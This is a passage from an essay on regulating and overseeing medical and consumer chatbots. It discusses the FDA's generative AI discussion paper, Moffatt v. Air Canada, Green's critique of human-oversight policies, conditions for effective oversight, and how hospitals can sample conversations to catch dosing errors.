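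The exemption is weak because it requires only that professionals can review the basis for a recommendation, not that they do so successfully. FDA says only that some developers may need to run usability tests. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues suggests this is not enough, since doctors who could read the system's sources still missed most of its errors.

Patients fall outside the exemption because the statute mentions only professionals. The practical reason for excluding them is that reviewing the basis for a recommendation takes medical knowledge. FDA addressed the problem again in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which does not change policy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering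 whether tools for patients carry greater risk because patients may be less able to judge an output's reliability.

FDA's discussion paper would rate each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low and advice on adjusting insulin would rank high, though both are only information, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Advice to triple a dose of losartan would probably rank closer to the insulin advice. A disclaimer might not change that, since FDA believes adding "talk to your doctor" may not make an answer less directive, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

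The regulatory status of general-purpose chatbots remains uncertain. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, OpenAI markets ChatGPT Health as not being a diagnostic tool, probably to stay outside the definition of a device. *AI in Medicine* argues that a maker's statement of purpose is not enough to escape regulation. MedTech Dive reports that FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that uses generative AI. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through the process, counts one, UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. The counts may differ because UpDoc uses a language model for the conversation but relies on a fixed protocol behind it. By either count, very few of the chatbots that patients consult have been through FDA's review.

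### Lawyers' duties

A lawyer who uses a chatbot remains responsible for the result. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) advises that the amount of verification required depends on the tool and the task, and that managers must set policies and train staff. In *Ayinde*, the English High Court also called for practical measures from the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers, because guidance alone had not stopped lawyers from citing invented cases.

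These rules treat checking as part of a job. The employer must make it possible, and a court or professional body can punish failure to check. A tenant who asks the same chatbot about an eviction notice has no such support, and if he doesn't check the answer, he bears the loss himself.

### The airline that blamed its customer

A Canadian case tested whether a company can expect its customers to check its chatbot's answers. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the airline's site that correctly stated that Air Canada did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt flew and claimed the money, and Air Canada refused.

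In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer, and that the correct information was on a page of its website. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was right and another wrong. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

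Moffatt had excellent help in judging whether to trust the chatbot's answer, by the standards of the experiments on sources. The link was real and relevant, and he could have found the error by clicking it. The tribunal still did not expect him to cross-check. The decision came from a small-claims body and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to a hospital whose chatbot contradicts the hospital's own leaflet.

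In 2025, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*, partly because the user had seen warnings about errors. ChatGPT had falsely told the user, a journalist, that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim and didn't publish it. Defamation depends on what a reader could reasonably believe about someone else, so the case doesn't settle who pays when a user is harmed by relying on a wrong answer. But it gives providers a legal reason to display warnings, whether or not these help anyone spot an error.

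### Green's case against relying on human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He starts from evidence that people cannot provide the required oversight, because they are poor at judging an algorithm's output and often override it in the wrong cases.

Green argues that a policy requiring human oversight can be worse than useless. Because a person is formally in charge, an agency can adopt a flawed system without having to show that it is safe. When the system causes harm, blame tends to fall on the person who approved its output, while the agency that chose it and the company that built it avoid responsibility.

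The same argument applies to a chatbot that gives a dose and then tells the user to check important information. The provider can describe the user as part of its safety measures, although the warning does nothing to help him find the error. If he takes the wrong dose, the provider can reply that it told him to check, which is much the same defence that Air Canada tried.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan. This demand could keep out tools that do more good than harm, but it is possible to meet. The evaluation of the Penda Health tool in Nairobi measured what clinicians did with the AI's warnings, which is the kind of evidence Green asks for.

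His critique also needs some adjustment, because it concerns officials who make decisions about other people, while a patient decides about his own body. Telling a patient that a chatbot makes mistakes is honest and may be useful. The problem is when the provider counts this warning as protection without measuring its effect.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that a person needs four things to oversee a system: enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The table applies these conditions to the patient and to a pharmacist who uses the chatbot at work.

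| Condition | The patient at home | The pharmacist at work |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal power** | He decides what he swallows, but can't change the chatbot for anyone else | She can change the advice her patient gets, but usually not the chatbot |
| **Access to the facts** | He knows his diagnosis, but not that the dose limit depends on it | She knows the drug and has reference works, but may not know the diagnosis |
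| **Self-control** | He may be ill, worried or in a hurry | She may be tired or have a queue of customers |
| **Fitting intentions** | He wants the right dose, but came for an answer and not to inspect one | Her licence gives her a reason to check, while her employer may reward speed |

The patient falls short of the conditions mainly because he lacks access to the facts. He already has every reason to want the right dose, so more motivation would not help him much, but a chatbot that asked for his diagnosis would. By contrast, he would meet all four conditions if a bank's chatbot misstated his income, provided the bank had to listen to him.

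The pharmacist comes much closer to meeting the requirement, though pressure and lack of time are likely to weaken her checking. Her employer can help with both, which is presumably why Article 26 mentions support as well as competence.

Sterz and colleagues derived their conditions by reasoning about responsibility and did not measure them. People can disagree about what counts as "enough" power or "suitable" access. The conditions are more useful for finding out why a proposed overseer would fail than for certifying that one will succeed.

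### User checks as an extra layer

A person can accept these arguments and still want users to check answers. If a hospital tests its chatbot, monitors it and takes responsibility for its mistakes, a patient who notices an error adds protection without burdening anyone else. Green's objection applies more strongly to user checks that replace the hospital's responsibility than to checks that supplement it.

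That reply is good, but an extra layer of checking can overturn correct answers. The better the hospital does its own job, the more likely the extra layer is to do more harm than good.

The hospital can avoid most of that harm by asking patients to report doubts to its staff instead of acting on them without help. If 20 of 1,000 answers were wrong and patients checked all 1,000 at the rates in the opening section's worked example, they would doubt 12 of the wrong answers and about 20 of the right ones. If all 32 went to a pharmacist who confirmed the right answers and corrected 90% of the wrong ones, the error rate would fall from 2% to about 0.9%. It would rise to 2.9% if patients acted on their doubts without help. Patients check equally well in both cases, so the improvement comes from having someone competent settle each doubt.

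The reply also depends on there being a responsible deployer. When the man asks a general-purpose chatbot about losartan, no hospital or bank has deployed it. Only the provider could test answers or pass a doubtful question to a person, and it has few legal duties for his question.

Staff may also review less if they assume that patients will complain, and patients may check less if they know that staff are watching. A hospital can guard against the first risk by assuming that no patient checks the answers when it decides whether the chatbot is safe enough. It should count patients' checks towards safety only if it has measured how many errors they catch.

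### What a responsible deployer would do

FDA's discussion paper proposes ten areas for testing medical chatbots before release, and Innolitics' summary of them includes several that match failures in the experiments. Two of these are whether the chatbot gathers the information it needs, for example by asking what the losartan is for, and whether it expresses doubt when it should. False confidence counts as a safety failure. The tests should cover the finished product and not only the model inside it. The study by Bean and colleagues gives a reason to include lay users too, because the models in it did far better alone than with people.

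The deployer has to keep monitoring the chatbot after release, especially because the model's provider may change the model. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the forms of monitoring under discussion: repeating the tests, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watching for a gradual decline in performance. The discussion paper is aimed at manufacturers, but a hospital could use the same methods.

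How the hospital picks its sample makes a large difference. If reviewers read a random share *s* of the conversations, and *k* of the conversations contain a serious error, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month, that 200 of them are about doses, and that it gets 10 of those wrong. Reviewers who read 300 conversations at random (*s* = 0.03) have a 26% chance of reading at least one of the errors. If they instead read 60 of the 200 conversations about doses (*s* = 0.3), the chance is 97%, with a fifth as many conversations to read. If they recognise only 60% of the errors they read, their chance of catching at least one is still about 86%. The hospital would also need a lawful basis for letting staff read patients' messages.

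Sampling finds a fault only after it has reached patients. The FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells help with such monitoring, strongly favours this, partly because studies before release are expensive and cover only one version of the product. This approach seems reasonable for advice on poison ivy, where early mistakes would be minor, but much less so for advice on insulin.

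For the riskiest questions, the deployer can have the chatbot refer the user to a member of staff. FDA's paper counts both too many and too few referrals as harms, and staff time is limited. A pharmacist who spent five minutes on each of the 200 dose questions would need about 17 hours a month. If the chatbot first asked for the diagnosis and referred only the quarter of cases it still could not settle, the pharmacist would need about four hours. Staff would then also need to sample the cases the chatbot did not refer, since it may be wrong about which ones it has settled.
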